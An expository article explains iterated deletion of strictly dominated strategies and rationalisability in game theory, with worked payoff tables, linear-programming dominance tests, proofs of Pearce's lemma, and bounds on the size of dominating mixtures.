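# Iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies and the rationalisable outcomes of a game

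## Games, beliefs and dominated strategies

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gets depends on what the others do as well. Game theorists often want to know how much they can infer about the result from only the rules, the players' preferences, and the assumption that the players are rational and take each other to be rational. The standard way to draw that inference is iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some alternative gives the player a better result whatever the others do. The procedure deletes every such strategy, then deletes any that are strictly dominated in the smaller game that remains, and repeats this until there are none left. The outcomes that survive are the game's rationalisable outcomes. They are the ones that can arise when every player is rational, believes the others are, believes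 that they believe it, and so on without end, an assumption called common belief in rationality.

The procedure works on a strategic game, which consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. Each player chooses without knowing the others' choices, though they need not all choose at the same time. A strategy can be a plan for every eventuality, so the model also covers situations that unfold over time, provided each player settles on a plan at the start. An outcome is a combination of strategies, one for each player.

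In a game between Ann and Bob, Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column. The payoffs come from *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005). The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ann can also choose at random by playing a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's own strategies. If she tosses a fair coin between Top and Bottom, her expected payoff (the average, weighted by the probabilities) is 3.5 when Bob plays Left and 1 when he plays Right. Whether people really randomise is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that some theorists instead read a mixed strategy as a description of the opponents' uncertainty about a player.

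A belief is a probability distribution over the strategy combinations of the other players, and a best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff under a given belief. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will play Left with probability *p*. Her expected payoff is 4*p* from Top, 1 from Middle, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from Bottom. Top is a best response when *p* is at least 2/3, Bottom is a best response when *p* is at most 2/3, and Middle is never a best response. Bob's payoff from Left is 1 higher than from Right if Ann plays Middle, 1 lower if she plays Top, and 2 lower if she plays Bottom. Left can therefore be a best response only if he thinks she will play Middle with probability at least 1/2.

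Nash equilibrium adds the requirement that players' beliefs be true. It is an outcome, possibly in mixed strategies, in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the others actually do. The game in the table has one, Bottom with Right. Given Right, Ann gets 2 from Bottom and less from anything else, and given Bottom, Bob gets 2 from Right and 0 from Left. Nash equilibrium is the best-known example of a solution concept, a rule that assigns to each game the outcomes it predicts or recommends.

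### Three deletions

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, gives a higher payoff against every combination of the others' strategies. Bottom strictly dominates Middle, since it gives Ann 3 instead of 1 against Left and 2 instead of 1 against Right. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination. If Middle gave Ann 2 against Right, Bottom would dominate it only weakly, and Ann would have no reason to avoid Middle if she were certain of Right. The case for deleting weakly dominated strategies is therefore weaker, and the result can depend on the order of deletion.

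With the original payoffs, Middle goes first. This takes nothing but Ann's own rationality; what she thinks about Bob is irrelevant, because Middle is worse in both columns. The deletion leaves a reduced game, the same game with fewer strategies and otherwise unchanged payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

With Ann's Middle deleted, Right gives Bob a higher payoff than Left in both remaining rows, 3 against 2 and 2 against 0, so Bob's Left is deleted second. Right did not give him a higher payoff in every row before Middle was deleted. The second deletion requires Bob both to be rational and to believe that Ann is rational, since he gives Middle a probability of zero only if he believes this.

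Right is now Bob's only remaining strategy. Against it, Top gives Ann 0 and Bottom gives her 2, so Top is the third deletion and only Bottom with Right survives. For this step Ann must be rational, believe that Bob is rational, and believe that Bob believes that she is rational. The last condition is needed because a rational Bob who thought Ann quite likely to play Middle could well choose Left, and Ann's best choice against Left is Top. Each player must also have correct beliefs about the other's payoffs, since the deletions depend on them.

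The surviving outcome is not especially good for the players. At Top with Left, Ann would get 4 instead of 2 and Bob would still get 2. But Bob has no reason to play Left against Top, since he does better with Right. Deletion removes strategies that an individual player has reason to avoid, without considering the players' combined payoff.

### Choices that a player can justify

The same conclusion follows from starting with a strategy and looking for beliefs that would justify it. To justify Top, Ann must believe that Bob will play Left with probability at least 2/3. If she takes Bob to be rational, she must also suppose that he has a belief that makes Left sensible, and any such belief has her playing Middle with probability at least 1/2. The justification of Top therefore fails, because it requires Bob to expect Ann to make a choice that no belief of hers could support.

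In *Rationalizability and Iterated Elimination of Dominated Actions*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2005) give an example in which such a chain can run much longer. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a whole number, here from 180 to 300, and the payoffs reward whoever names the lower one. Naming 298 is a best response to the belief that the other player will name 299, and 299 is a best response to 300. No belief makes 300 a best response, because 299 does better against high numbers, and some mixture of lower numbers does better than 300 whatever the other player names.

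A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players' strategies, each strategy given weight by that belief is a best response to a belief its own player could hold, and so on without end. To show this, it is enough to show that the strategy belongs to a best-reply set. A best-reply set consists of a set of strategies *Z*ᵢ for each player *i*, where every strategy in *Z*ᵢ is a best response to some belief that puts all its probability on combinations drawn from the other players' sets. Every strategy given weight by such a belief is also in one of these sets, so it has a supporting belief of the same kind, and the chain of beliefs can always continue. An outcome is rationalisable if every strategy in it is rationalisable.

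In Ann and Bob's game, Bottom and Right form a best-reply set. No larger one exists, because a set containing Top would need Left, a set containing Left would need Middle, and Middle is not a best response to any belief. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the union of two best-reply sets is also a best-reply set, so every game of this kind has a largest one, which contains exactly the rationalisable strategies. With three or more players, a player's belief may treat the opponents' choices as correlated.

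All strategies that players use with positive probability in a Nash equilibrium are rationalisable, since together they form a best-reply set. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, so every finite game has a rationalisable outcome. But a rationalisable outcome need not be a Nash equilibrium, and the simplest example is matching pennies. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Bob wins if they differ.

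| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is a Nash equilibrium, because in each of the four the loser would have gained by showing the other side. A mixture that favours one side is not an equilibrium either. If Ann favoured Heads even slightly, Bob's best response would be to play Tails for certain, and Ann's best response to that would be to play Tails for certain too. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side with probability one half.

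Yet all four outcomes are rationalisable. Ann can play Heads because she expects Bob to play Heads. She can think that he will do so because he expects her to play Tails, that he expects this because he thinks she expects him to play Tails, and that he thinks this because he believes she expects him to expect Heads. This brings her back to the start, and the reasoning can repeat indefinitely. If both then play Heads, Ann's belief was right and Bob's was wrong. Rationality does not rule that out, because Bob could base his belief only on the game. Deletion removes nothing either, as neither player has a strictly dominated strategy. MIT OpenCourseWare's course chapter *Rationalizability* concludes that "we cannot say what the players will do".

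Deletion may remove nothing even when a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies. Spohn (1982), in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, describes a game between Charlie and Lucy in which Lucy loses whatever Charlie wins. Charlie chooses a row and Lucy a column, and Charlie's payoffs are 2, 3, 3 in the first row, 1, 0, 4 in the second and 1, 4, 0 in the third. The first row and first column form an equilibrium. But every row is a best response to some column and every column to some row, so no strategy can be deleted.

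### Where the ideas came from

Deletion is much older than the notion of a rationalisable outcome. Nash observed in 1951 that eliminating one player's strategies may make it possible to eliminate another's. He valued this as an aid to finding equilibria and used it to analyse a simplified three-player poker game. In 1953 David Gale applied successive elimination to games in which players move in turn and see all earlier moves, according to *Generalizing Gale’s theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*. Luce and Raiffa discussed repeated deletion in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), which *This Week’s Citation Classic* describes as the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades.

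Later researchers asked a different question, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Armbruster and Böge in 1979. Spohn also took this approach. He assumed that the players' payoffs and rationality are mutually known and found that this yields only the round-by-round removal of strictly dominated strategies. To reach equilibrium, he also had to assume that the players know each other's beliefs about what will be played. Rationalisability got its name in 1984, in two independent papers. In one of them, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, Pearce (1984) examined what can be inferred about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and their information, and concluded that rationalisable outcomes are not always Nash equilibria.

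In the other paper, *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argues more fully against the idea that rational players must play an equilibrium. He starts from the ordinary theory of individual choice, in which a rational person maximises expected payoff under some probability assessment that fits everything the person knows. He treats another player's choice as one more uncertain event. Since players in a strategic game can't see each other's choices, each can only optimise against a belief that is consistent with the others' rationality. Equilibrium also requires these beliefs to be correct, which Bernheim regards as a psychological hypothesis that is plausible in some games and not in others.

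Bernheim rejected the argument that players who start with mistaken beliefs will learn. If the same players meet repeatedly and know it, they are playing a new, larger game, and each chooses a strategy for it in the same ignorance as before. His objection holds for fixed opponents but does not rule out all learning. Osborne describes large populations from which new opponents are drawn at random each period, so that individuals learn what people usually do without having to worry about meeting the same person again. If play settles down in this setting, it settles on an equilibrium. This does not help with a game that strangers play only once.

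Bernheim conceded that an agreement before play makes equilibrium likely, even if nobody can enforce it, because each player then has a reason to expect the others to keep to it. But a player who expects the opponent to break the agreement, and thinks the opponent expects the same, may rationally break it. Without an agreement, people may still converge on whatever seems obvious to all of them. In an example Bernheim took from Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two locals go to Grand Central Station and two tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a local who has to meet a tourist has no obvious place to go if each knows the other's habits. Similarly, in a three-player game with several equilibria, a player may expect one opponent to act on one equilibrium and the other opponent to act on another, and the best response to these expectations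 may belong to neither equilibrium.

Bernheim also gave a game in which each player has four strategies and the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3. If both players use only their first and third strategies, they are effectively playing matching pennies for larger stakes, and if each is equally likely to outguess the other, they average 3.5 each. Both strategies are rationalisable for each player, by the same kind of circle as before. It would be odd to call two people irrational for playing in a way that leaves both better off on average, though he offered the example as suggestive, not as a proof.

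Equilibrium is still useful. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, treat it as the answer to a different question: what must an established way of playing a game be like if knowing about it gives no one a reason to depart from it? They agree that rationality and common knowledge of the game yield rather weak predictions. The two approaches can also coincide, as in the game that opened this section, where the equilibrium is the only rationalisable outcome. In such cases Bernheim too thought there were very compelling reasons to expect the equilibrium.

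When the numbers of players and strategies are finite, one can compute what rationality alone implies by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies. Each deletion leaves the game's rationalisable outcomes unchanged, and when no strictly dominated strategy is left, the remaining outcomes are exactly the rationalisable ones. Osborne also states, as part of the theorem, that the surviving set is unique, even though the procedure does not fix which dominated strategies to remove at each stage. The proof relies on the fact that, in a finite game, a strategy is strictly dominated precisely when no belief makes it a best response. This equivalence requires counting mixed strategies as possible dominators.

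## How to test whether a strategy is strictly dominated

The obvious test is to compare the strategy with each of the player's other strategies in turn and check whether any of them gives a higher payoff against every combination of the other players' strategies. This is quick, because the time it takes grows only in proportion to the size of the game (Ganzfried 2025, *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*). It was enough for the opening game, where Bottom by itself gave a higher payoff than Middle in both columns. But it can miss strategies that a rational player would never choose. Suppose Ann has three strategies, T, M and B, with the payoffs below. Bob's payoffs don't affect the test.

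| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3 | 0 |
| **M** | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 3 |

T gives Ann a higher payoff than M against Left and a lower one against Right, and B does the reverse, so the pairwise test does not show that M is strictly dominated. But if Ann plays T and B with probability 1/2 each, her expected payoff is 1.5 in either column, while M gives her only 1. More generally, if she plays T with probability *t* and B otherwise, she expects 3*t* against Left and 3(1 − *t*) against Right, so the mixture strictly dominates M whenever *t* is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

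The mixture of T and B counts against M even if Ann would never randomise. If she thinks Bob will play Left with probability *p*, she expects 3*p* from T and 3(1 − *p*) from B, and the larger of these is always at least 1.5. So she always has a pure strategy that is better than M, although which one depends on *p*. With the mixture, we can prove this for all beliefs at once.

Now suppose M gives a different payoff *m*, the same in both columns. If *m* is below 1.5, the even mixture still strictly dominates M. If *m* is 1.5 or more, M is a best response to the belief that the two columns are equally likely, because T and B each give 1.5 under that belief. So for every value of *m*, M is either strictly dominated or a best response to some belief, but never both. Pearce's lemma, proved below, extends this result to every strategy in every finite game.

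### The general test

With more strategies, trying out mixtures by hand soon becomes hopeless, but a linear program can do the search. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers solve even large ones efficiently. Let *s* be the strategy under test and let *u*(*k*, *c*) be the player's payoff from strategy *k* in column *c*, where each column stands for one combination of the others' strategies. The program chooses a probability *q*ₖ for each of the player's other strategies, together with a number *d*:

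maximise *d*

subject to Σₖ *q*ₖ *u*(*k*, *c*) − *u*(*s*, *c*) ≥ *d* for every column *c*,

with Σₖ *q*ₖ = 1 and every *q*ₖ ≥ 0.

The left side of the first constraint is the margin by which the mixture beats *s* in column *c*. Since *d* can't exceed any of these margins, maximising *d* makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The strategy *s* is strictly dominated exactly when the maximum *d* is positive. The optimal mixture then gives a higher payoff than *s* in every column, whereas if the maximum is zero or negative, every mixture fails to beat *s* in at least one column.

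For M in the table, the margins are 3*t* − 1 against Left and 3(1 − *t*) − 1 = 2 − 3*t* against Right. Raising *t* increases the first and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. That happens at *t* = 1/2, which gives an optimum of 0.5. If M's payoff is *m* instead of 1, the optimum is 1.5 − *m*, which is positive exactly when *m* is below 1.5.

The program checks only the columns, not Ann's uncertain beliefs about them. This is enough, as Cheng and Börgers (2023) explain in *Dominance and Optimality*, because the expected payoff under any belief is a weighted average of the payoffs in the columns. A mixture with a positive margin in every column therefore has a positive margin under every belief. The program also leaves *s* out of the mixture. If a mixture that includes *s* dominates *s*, then dropping *s* and scaling up the other probabilities to add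 up to 1 gives a mixture that still dominates *s*. *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* (2010) relies on this fact.

The same test for strict dominance works whether a player has one opponent or several. Conitzer and Sandholm (2005), in *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance*, treat several opponents as a single opponent who chooses a combination of their strategies. This opponent may have a great many strategies, but the description of the game gets no longer because it already lists a payoff for every combination. The opponents can be merged only for one test at a time, because repeated deletion has to test each opponent's own strategies.

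Conitzer and Sandholm use a slightly different program. They first add a constant to all payoffs to make them positive, which changes no comparison. They then find the smallest total weight on the player's strategies that gives at least as much as *s* in every column, without requiring the weights to add up to 1. If this total is below 1, *s* is strictly dominated, because putting the unused probability on any strategy raises the payoff in every column. Adding 1 to Ann's payoffs gives T (4, 1), M (2, 2) and B (1, 4). Weights of 2/5 on T and 2/5 on B match M exactly and leave 1/5 unused. Putting that 1/5 on T gives 2.8 against Left and 2.2 against Right, compared with 2 from M.

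### Pearce's lemma

The lemma is that in a finite game a strategy is strictly dominated, by a pure or a mixed strategy, if and only if no belief makes it a best response. To show that a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, suppose a mixture *q* strictly dominates *s*, and take any belief *μ* about the others' strategies. The expected gain *G*(*q*, *μ*) from switching from *s* to *q* is positive, because it is an average of *q*'s margins over *s* in the columns, all of which are positive. It is also an average of the gains from switching to each pure strategy in the mixture, so at least one of those gains is positive and *s* is not a best response to *μ*.

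The other direction has to produce a single mixture that works against all beliefs, when all we know is that for each belief there is some better strategy, possibly a different one each time. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, closes this gap. Imagine a contest in which one side chooses *q* to make *G* as large as possible and the other chooses *μ* to make it as small as possible. The theorem says that it makes no difference which side has to commit first:

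max over *q* of [min over *μ* of *G*(*q*, *μ*)] = min over *μ* of [max over *q* of *G*(*q*, *μ*)].

The left side is the optimum of the linear program, because the worst belief for a given mixture puts all its weight on the column with the smallest margin. On the right, the expression in brackets is the most the player could gain by switching from *s* under the belief *μ*. If *s* is a best response to no belief, this gain is positive for every *μ*. Because the gain varies continuously with *μ* and the set of beliefs is closed and bounded, some belief gives the smallest gain. The right side equals that gain, so it is positive. The left side is therefore positive too, and the mixture that attains it strictly dominates *s*.

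The same equation also covers strategies that are not dominated. If the optimum is zero or negative, then under the belief that attains the minimum on the right no alternative gains anything, so *s* is a best response to that belief. One can find the belief with a second linear program, called the dual of the first. It chooses a probability *μ*_c for each column, and a number *e*:

minimise *e*

subject to Σ_c *μ*_c [*u*(*k*, *c*) − *u*(*s*, *c*)] ≤ *e* for every other strategy *k*,

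with Σ_c *μ*_c = 1 and every *μ*_c ≥ 0.

The two programs have the same optimum by the duality theorem of linear programming, and this gives another proof of the lemma. *Computing the Equilibria of Bimatrix Games using Dominance Heuristics* tests strategies by searching for a belief in this way.

Either way, the test produces a certificate that anyone can check without solving a linear program. When M's payoff is 1, the certificate is the even mixture of T and B, which gives 1.5 in each column. When M's payoff is 2, the certificate is the belief that the columns are equally likely, under which M gives 2 and T and B give 1.5 each. By the easy half of the lemma, no strategy can have both kinds of certificate.

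Pearce's proof of the lemma relied on the existence of equilibria in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Cheng and Börgers prove it geometrically by plotting, for each belief, the gain from switching to each alternative. M's payoff is 1, and the gains from switching to T and to B are 3*p* − 1 and 2 − 3*p*, so the beliefs trace out a line segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1). M would be a best response wherever neither gain was positive, but the segment never enters that region because the two gains always add up to 1. A straight line therefore separates the segment from the region, and its slope determines the weights of a dominating mixture, which are equal in this example.

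The usual textbook proof shows that a strategy that is not strictly dominated is a best response to some belief. Each mixture is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against Left and against Right. If M is not strictly dominated and gives 2 against each column, no mixture lies in the region where both payoffs are above 2, and a line separates the mixtures from that region. One such line is where the two payoffs add up to 4. Its slope gives the columns equal weight, so M is a best response to the belief that Left and Right are equally likely.

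Pearce's result covers two-player games. According to *The Many Faces of Rationalizability*, Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook states it for any finite number of players and allows their beliefs to be correlated. If beliefs must be independent, a strategy that is not a best response to any belief may still be undominated.

### How many strategies a dominating mixture needs

Two strategies were enough to dominate M. More generally, *Rationalizability, Iterated Dominance, and the Theorems of Radon and Carathéodory* (Long, 2024) shows that if a player has *n* strategies and the opponent has *m*, any strictly dominated strategy of the player's is strictly dominated by a mixture of at most *m* strategies, or *n* − 1 if that is smaller. For example, if the player has ten strategies and the opponent has four, a mixture of at most four is always enough.

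The limit of *n* − 1 is immediate, since the dominated strategy need not be in the mixture. The limit of *m* comes from the geometry of beliefs. Beliefs about two columns form a line segment, beliefs about three form a triangle, and beliefs about *m* form a shape of *m* − 1 dimensions. Each alternative to *s* is better than *s* on one side of a flat boundary through this shape, that is, in an open half-space. By the lemma, *s* is strictly dominated exactly when these half-spaces together cover all beliefs. In Ann's game, T is better than M when *p* is above 1/3 and B is better when *p* is below 2/3, so the two of them cover the segment. However many other strategies Ann had, she would never need more than two, namely the one whose range extends furthest from each end. (An alternative that was better than M everywhere would be enough alone.)

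For larger *m*, Long uses Radon's theorem, by which any *m* + 1 points in a space of *m* − 1 dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. The convex hull of a group is the set of all weighted averages of its points. Suppose a cover of the beliefs consists of more than *m* half-spaces, all of them needed. Then each half-space contains a belief that no other half-space covers. Split these beliefs into two groups as the theorem allows, and take a belief *x* in the overlap. Some half-space must cover *x*. The belief that only this half-space covers is in one of the groups, so every member of the other group lies outside the half-space. But then all weighted averages of that other group, including *x*, lie outside it too, which is a contradiction. So at most *m* half-spaces are needed. Applying the lemma to *s* and only the alternatives that correspond to these half-spaces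 gives a dominating mixture of at most *m* strategies.

Long also uses the half-spaces to give a new proof of the lemma. If two half-spaces together cover a closed, bounded and convex set, then some half-space "between" them covers it alone, and that half-space corresponds to a mixture of the two strategies. Repeating this step merges all the alternatives into one mixture that is better than *s* under every belief.

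Long's second proof of the bound treats each strategy as a point whose *m* coordinates are its payoffs in the *m* columns, with a constant added to make them all positive. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in *m* dimensions is also a weighted average of at most *m* + 1 of them. The bound is *m*, so Long uses a variant that needs at most *m* points but lets the weights add up to less than 1. Scaling the weights back up to a total of 1 cannot lower the payoffs, because they are all positive, so the mixture of at most *m* strategies still dominates.

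In one of Long's examples, a strategy pays 0.2 in one column and 1 in the other. A mixture of three alternatives dominates it with payoffs of 0.45 and 1.07, but so does a mixture of just two of them, with weights 0.3 and 0.7 and payoffs of 0.48 and 1.03. In a game with *m* columns, a dominating mixture may need as many as *m* alternatives. Suppose *s* pays 1 in every column, and each of *m* alternatives pays 2*m* in its own column and 0 elsewhere. Mixing all *m* equally pays 2 in every column, which dominates *s*, but a mixture that omits one alternative pays 0 in that alternative's column and so does not dominate *s*.

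A particular game may allow a smaller mixture, but finding the smallest is much harder than finding one at all. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which no such method is known. Their proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks whether at most *k* sets from a given collection can together contain every element. Each element becomes a column, and each set becomes a strategy with payoff *k* + 1 in the columns of its elements and 0 elsewhere. A strategy with payoff 1 in every column is then strictly dominated by a mixture of at most *k* strategies exactly when *k* sets are enough to contain every element. For a small fixed *k* the problem is manageable, since one can run the linear program on each group of *k* strategies.

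### Where the test goes wrong in practice

A test that compares only pure strategies can miss a dominated strategy, as it did with M when M paid 1. A test that considers only beliefs that are certain of one column can delete a strategy that isn't dominated. Suppose M pays 2 instead. Ann's best choice is T if she is sure of Left and B if she is sure of Right, but it is M if she gives Left a probability strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, so M should stay. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) describes a game with a strategy that is not a best response to any pure strategy, even though nothing dominates it, strictly or weakly. Once mixed strategies are allowed, a strategy in a finite two-player game is strictly dominated exactly when it is never a best response.

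Ties can also be mistaken for strict dominance. If M's payoff is exactly 1.5, the even mixture of T and B gives the same payoff in both columns and the optimum is zero. M is not strictly dominated, because it is still a best response to the belief that the columns are equally likely. The optimum is also zero for Middle in the variant of the opening game where its payoff against Right is 2 and Bottom only weakly dominates it. To tell these cases apart, Conitzer and Sandholm use another linear program, which maximises the sum of the margins over all columns while keeping each one non-negative. The maximum is 0 for M, which is not weakly dominated, and 2 for Middle, which is weakly dominated. Cheng and Börgers call a strategy like M redundant, because a mixture of other strategies gives the same payoff under every belief. They prove that a strategy is the only best response to some belief exactly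 when it is neither weakly dominated nor redundant.

If payoffs could be any numbers, such ties would be rare. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that for generic payoffs, meaning all but an exceptional set, a weakly dominated action is also strictly dominated. But ties are common when strategies are plans for a game that unfolds over time, because two plans that differ only in a situation the opponent never lets arise give the same payoff. Rounding can also make a computer report a tiny positive optimum when the true value is zero, so checking the certificate in exact fractions is safer.

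A strategy that ties with one mixture may still be strictly dominated by another. Suppose M gives 1.5 against Left and 1 against Right. The even mixture of T and B only equals M against Left, but playing T with probability 0.6 gives 1.8 and 1.2, which is better in both columns. The linear program finds such a mixture because it searches over all of them.

The test also applies to mixed strategies, with the mixture's expected payoffs in place of those of *s*. If M's payoff is 2, it strictly dominates the even mixture of T and B. T and B are still each the best choice against one of the columns, so it would be wrong to delete them because they appear in a dominated mixture. Echenique and Friedenberg (2026), in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, point out that such mixtures can complicate research on how people reason. An observer who sees only that Ann played T cannot tell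 whether she chose it outright, which a belief could justify, or drew it at random from a mixture that no belief justifies.

Finally, the payoffs must measure how much the player values each result, including any dislike of risk. Conitzer and Sandholm prefer small dominating mixtures partly because a proof that uses a single pure strategy needs no assumption about attitudes to risk. Suppose the numbers in Ann's table are pounds, and she values an amount at its square root. M is then worth 1 to her, while the even mixture of T and B is worth half the square root of 3, or about 0.87, in each column. M is her best response if she thinks the columns are equally likely, so she has no reason to rule it out.

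## Repeating the deletion, and why the rationalisable outcomes stay the same

Each round of iterated deletion checks every remaining strategy and removes one or more of the strictly dominated ones, if there are any. In a finite game the procedure always ends, because every round but the last removes at least one strategy. No player runs out of strategies, because a player's best remaining strategy against any combination of the other players' remaining strategies is never strictly dominated.

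### Bernheim's game

Bernheim used this game to compare equilibrium play with a guessing contest, and Osborne and Rubinstein set it as an exercise with the payoffs below. Ann chooses a row and Bob chooses a column.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ | b₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **a₂** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **a₃** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| **a₄** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

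Each of Ann's rows is her best response to some column: a₃ to b₁, a₂ to b₂, a₁ to b₃ and a₄ to b₄. Bob's first three columns are best responses to a₁, a₂ and a₃ respectively, so only b₄ could be strictly dominated. The even mixture of b₁ and b₃ strictly dominates it, because the mixture pays Bob 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 0 against the four rows, while b₄ pays 1, 1, 1 and −1. No single column dominates b₄, since b₁ pays less against a₃, b₃ pays less against a₁, and b₂ pays less against a₄. The first round can therefore delete only b₄.

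The only positive payoff from a₄ was the 10 it yielded against b₄. Without b₄, it yields 0 in every column, while a₂ yields 5, 3 and 5, so a₄ is deleted next. Each of the six remaining strategies is a best response to one of the others, so the procedure stops with three strategies for each player and nine outcomes.

Only one of the nine is a Nash equilibrium, a₂ with b₂, and there is no equilibrium in mixed strategies. Bernheim states this without proof, but it follows from the payoffs. Against the first three rows, b₂ gives Bob 5, 3 and 5, while the even mixture of b₁ and b₃ gives him only 3.5, 2 and 3.5. So b₁ and b₃ can't both be best responses to the same belief, and in an equilibrium Bob uses at most one of them. Suppose he does not use b₃. Then a₂ is better for Ann than a₁ against both b₁ and b₂, so she does not use a₁. Without a₁, b₂ is better for Bob than b₁, so he plays b₂ and Ann's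 best response is a₂. If he avoids b₁ instead, the same argument with the first and third strategies exchanged leads to the same equilibrium.

This argument relies on each player's beliefs being correct. Without that requirement, a cycle of beliefs like the one in matching pennies justifies a₁ and a₃. Ann can play a₁ if she expects b₃. Bob would play b₃ if he expected a₃, Ann would play a₃ if she expected b₁, and Bob would play b₁ if he expected a₁, which completes the cycle. Starting the cycle at a₃, b₁ or b₃ justifies that strategy in the same way. At each step, the player is certain which strategy the other will play. Bernheim called such beliefs unrealistic and used them only to keep the example simple.

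When beliefs are limited to certainties of this kind, a two-player game can be drawn as a diagram with a point for each strategy and an arrow from each strategy to every opposing strategy to which it is a best response. *The Complexity of Iterated Strategy Elimination* (Pauly, 2009) uses a similar construction. A strategy with no outgoing arrow has no justification, so we erase it and the arrows that lead to it, then repeat the process. The strategies that remain are those from which some path of arrows leads into a cycle. In Bernheim's game, b₄ has no outgoing arrow and the only arrow from a₄ leads to b₄, so both disappear. The other strategies lie either on the cycle of four or on the shorter one between a₂ and b₂. In other games this method can erase too much, because a strategy may be a best response only to an uncertain belief.

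### Why one round of deletion changes nothing

Let *G* be a finite game, and let *G*′ be the game left after one round of deleting some of *G*'s strictly dominated strategies. The theorem is that *G* and *G*′ have the same rationalisable outcomes. A strategy is rationalisable if it belongs to a best-reply set, so it is enough to prove that the two games have the same best-reply sets.

First, every best-reply set of *G* is also a best-reply set of *G*′. Each strategy in the set is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to strategies in the set. By the easy half of Pearce's lemma, a strictly dominated strategy is never a best response, so the deletion removes nothing from the set. The supporting beliefs are therefore still available in *G*′, and a strategy that was best among all the player's strategies in *G* is still best among those that remain.

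The other direction needs more care, because a strategy can be a best response in a smaller game only because a better one is missing. For example, deleting Bottom from the opening game would make Middle Ann's best response to Right. But Bottom is not strictly dominated, and deleting a strictly dominated strategy never has this effect.

To see why, take a best-reply set of *G*′, a strategy *s* in it, and the belief *μ* that supports *s*. Let *d* be any strategy of the same player that the round deleted. Some mixture *q* of surviving strategies strictly dominates *d* in *G*, as the next paragraphs prove. Under the belief *μ*, then,

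expected payoff of *d* < expected payoff of *q* ≤ expected payoff of *s*.

The first inequality holds because *q* gives a higher payoff than *d* against every combination. The second holds because the payoff of *q* is an average over surviving strategies, none of which does better than *s* under *μ*. Restoring *d* therefore gives the player nothing better than *s*, so *s* is still a best response to *μ* in *G*. The same is true of every strategy in the set, so the set is a best-reply set of *G*.

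The remaining step is to find the mixture *q*. If the round deleted only *d*, solving the linear program for *d* has already produced one, since the program leaves *d* out of the mixture. If the round deleted several strategies, the mixture that dominates one of them may include another deleted strategy. Suppose three strategies give Ann payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 whatever Bob does. The first dominates the second, and the second dominates the third, so one round may delete both the second and the third. Deleting both is still justified, because the first also dominates the third.

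The Persistence Lemma in *Direct Proofs of Order Independence* extends this to mixtures. We list the player's deleted strategies as *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₖ. We take a mixture that dominates *d*₁ and, if it includes *d*₁, drop *d*₁ and scale up the other probabilities. We then take a mixture that dominates *d*₂, replace any weight on *d*₁ with the mixture just found, which can only raise the payoffs, and drop *d*₂ in the same way. Continuing down the list gives each deleted strategy a dominating mixture that uses neither that strategy nor any earlier one. The mixture for *d*ₖ therefore contains only survivors. The mixture for an earlier strategy may still contain later ones, but replacing each of these in turn with its own mixture removes them all.

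The argument works because there are finitely many strategies. With infinitely many, each strategy might be dominated only by others that are themselves dominated.

### When nothing is left to delete

One round of deletion preserves the best-reply sets, so any number of rounds does too. No round removes a rationalisable strategy, and the only remaining question is whether the final game also contains strategies that are not rationalisable.

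No strategy in the final game is strictly dominated. By the harder half of Pearce's lemma, each is a best response, within that game, to some belief about the other players' surviving strategies. The surviving strategies therefore form a best-reply set of the final game. They remain a best-reply set as the deleted strategies are restored round by round, in reverse order, so they also form one in the original game. Every survivor is therefore rationalisable, and the procedure ends with exactly the rationalisable strategies.

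Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) note the same equivalence in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*. It holds provided that a player's beliefs may treat different opponents' choices as correlated.

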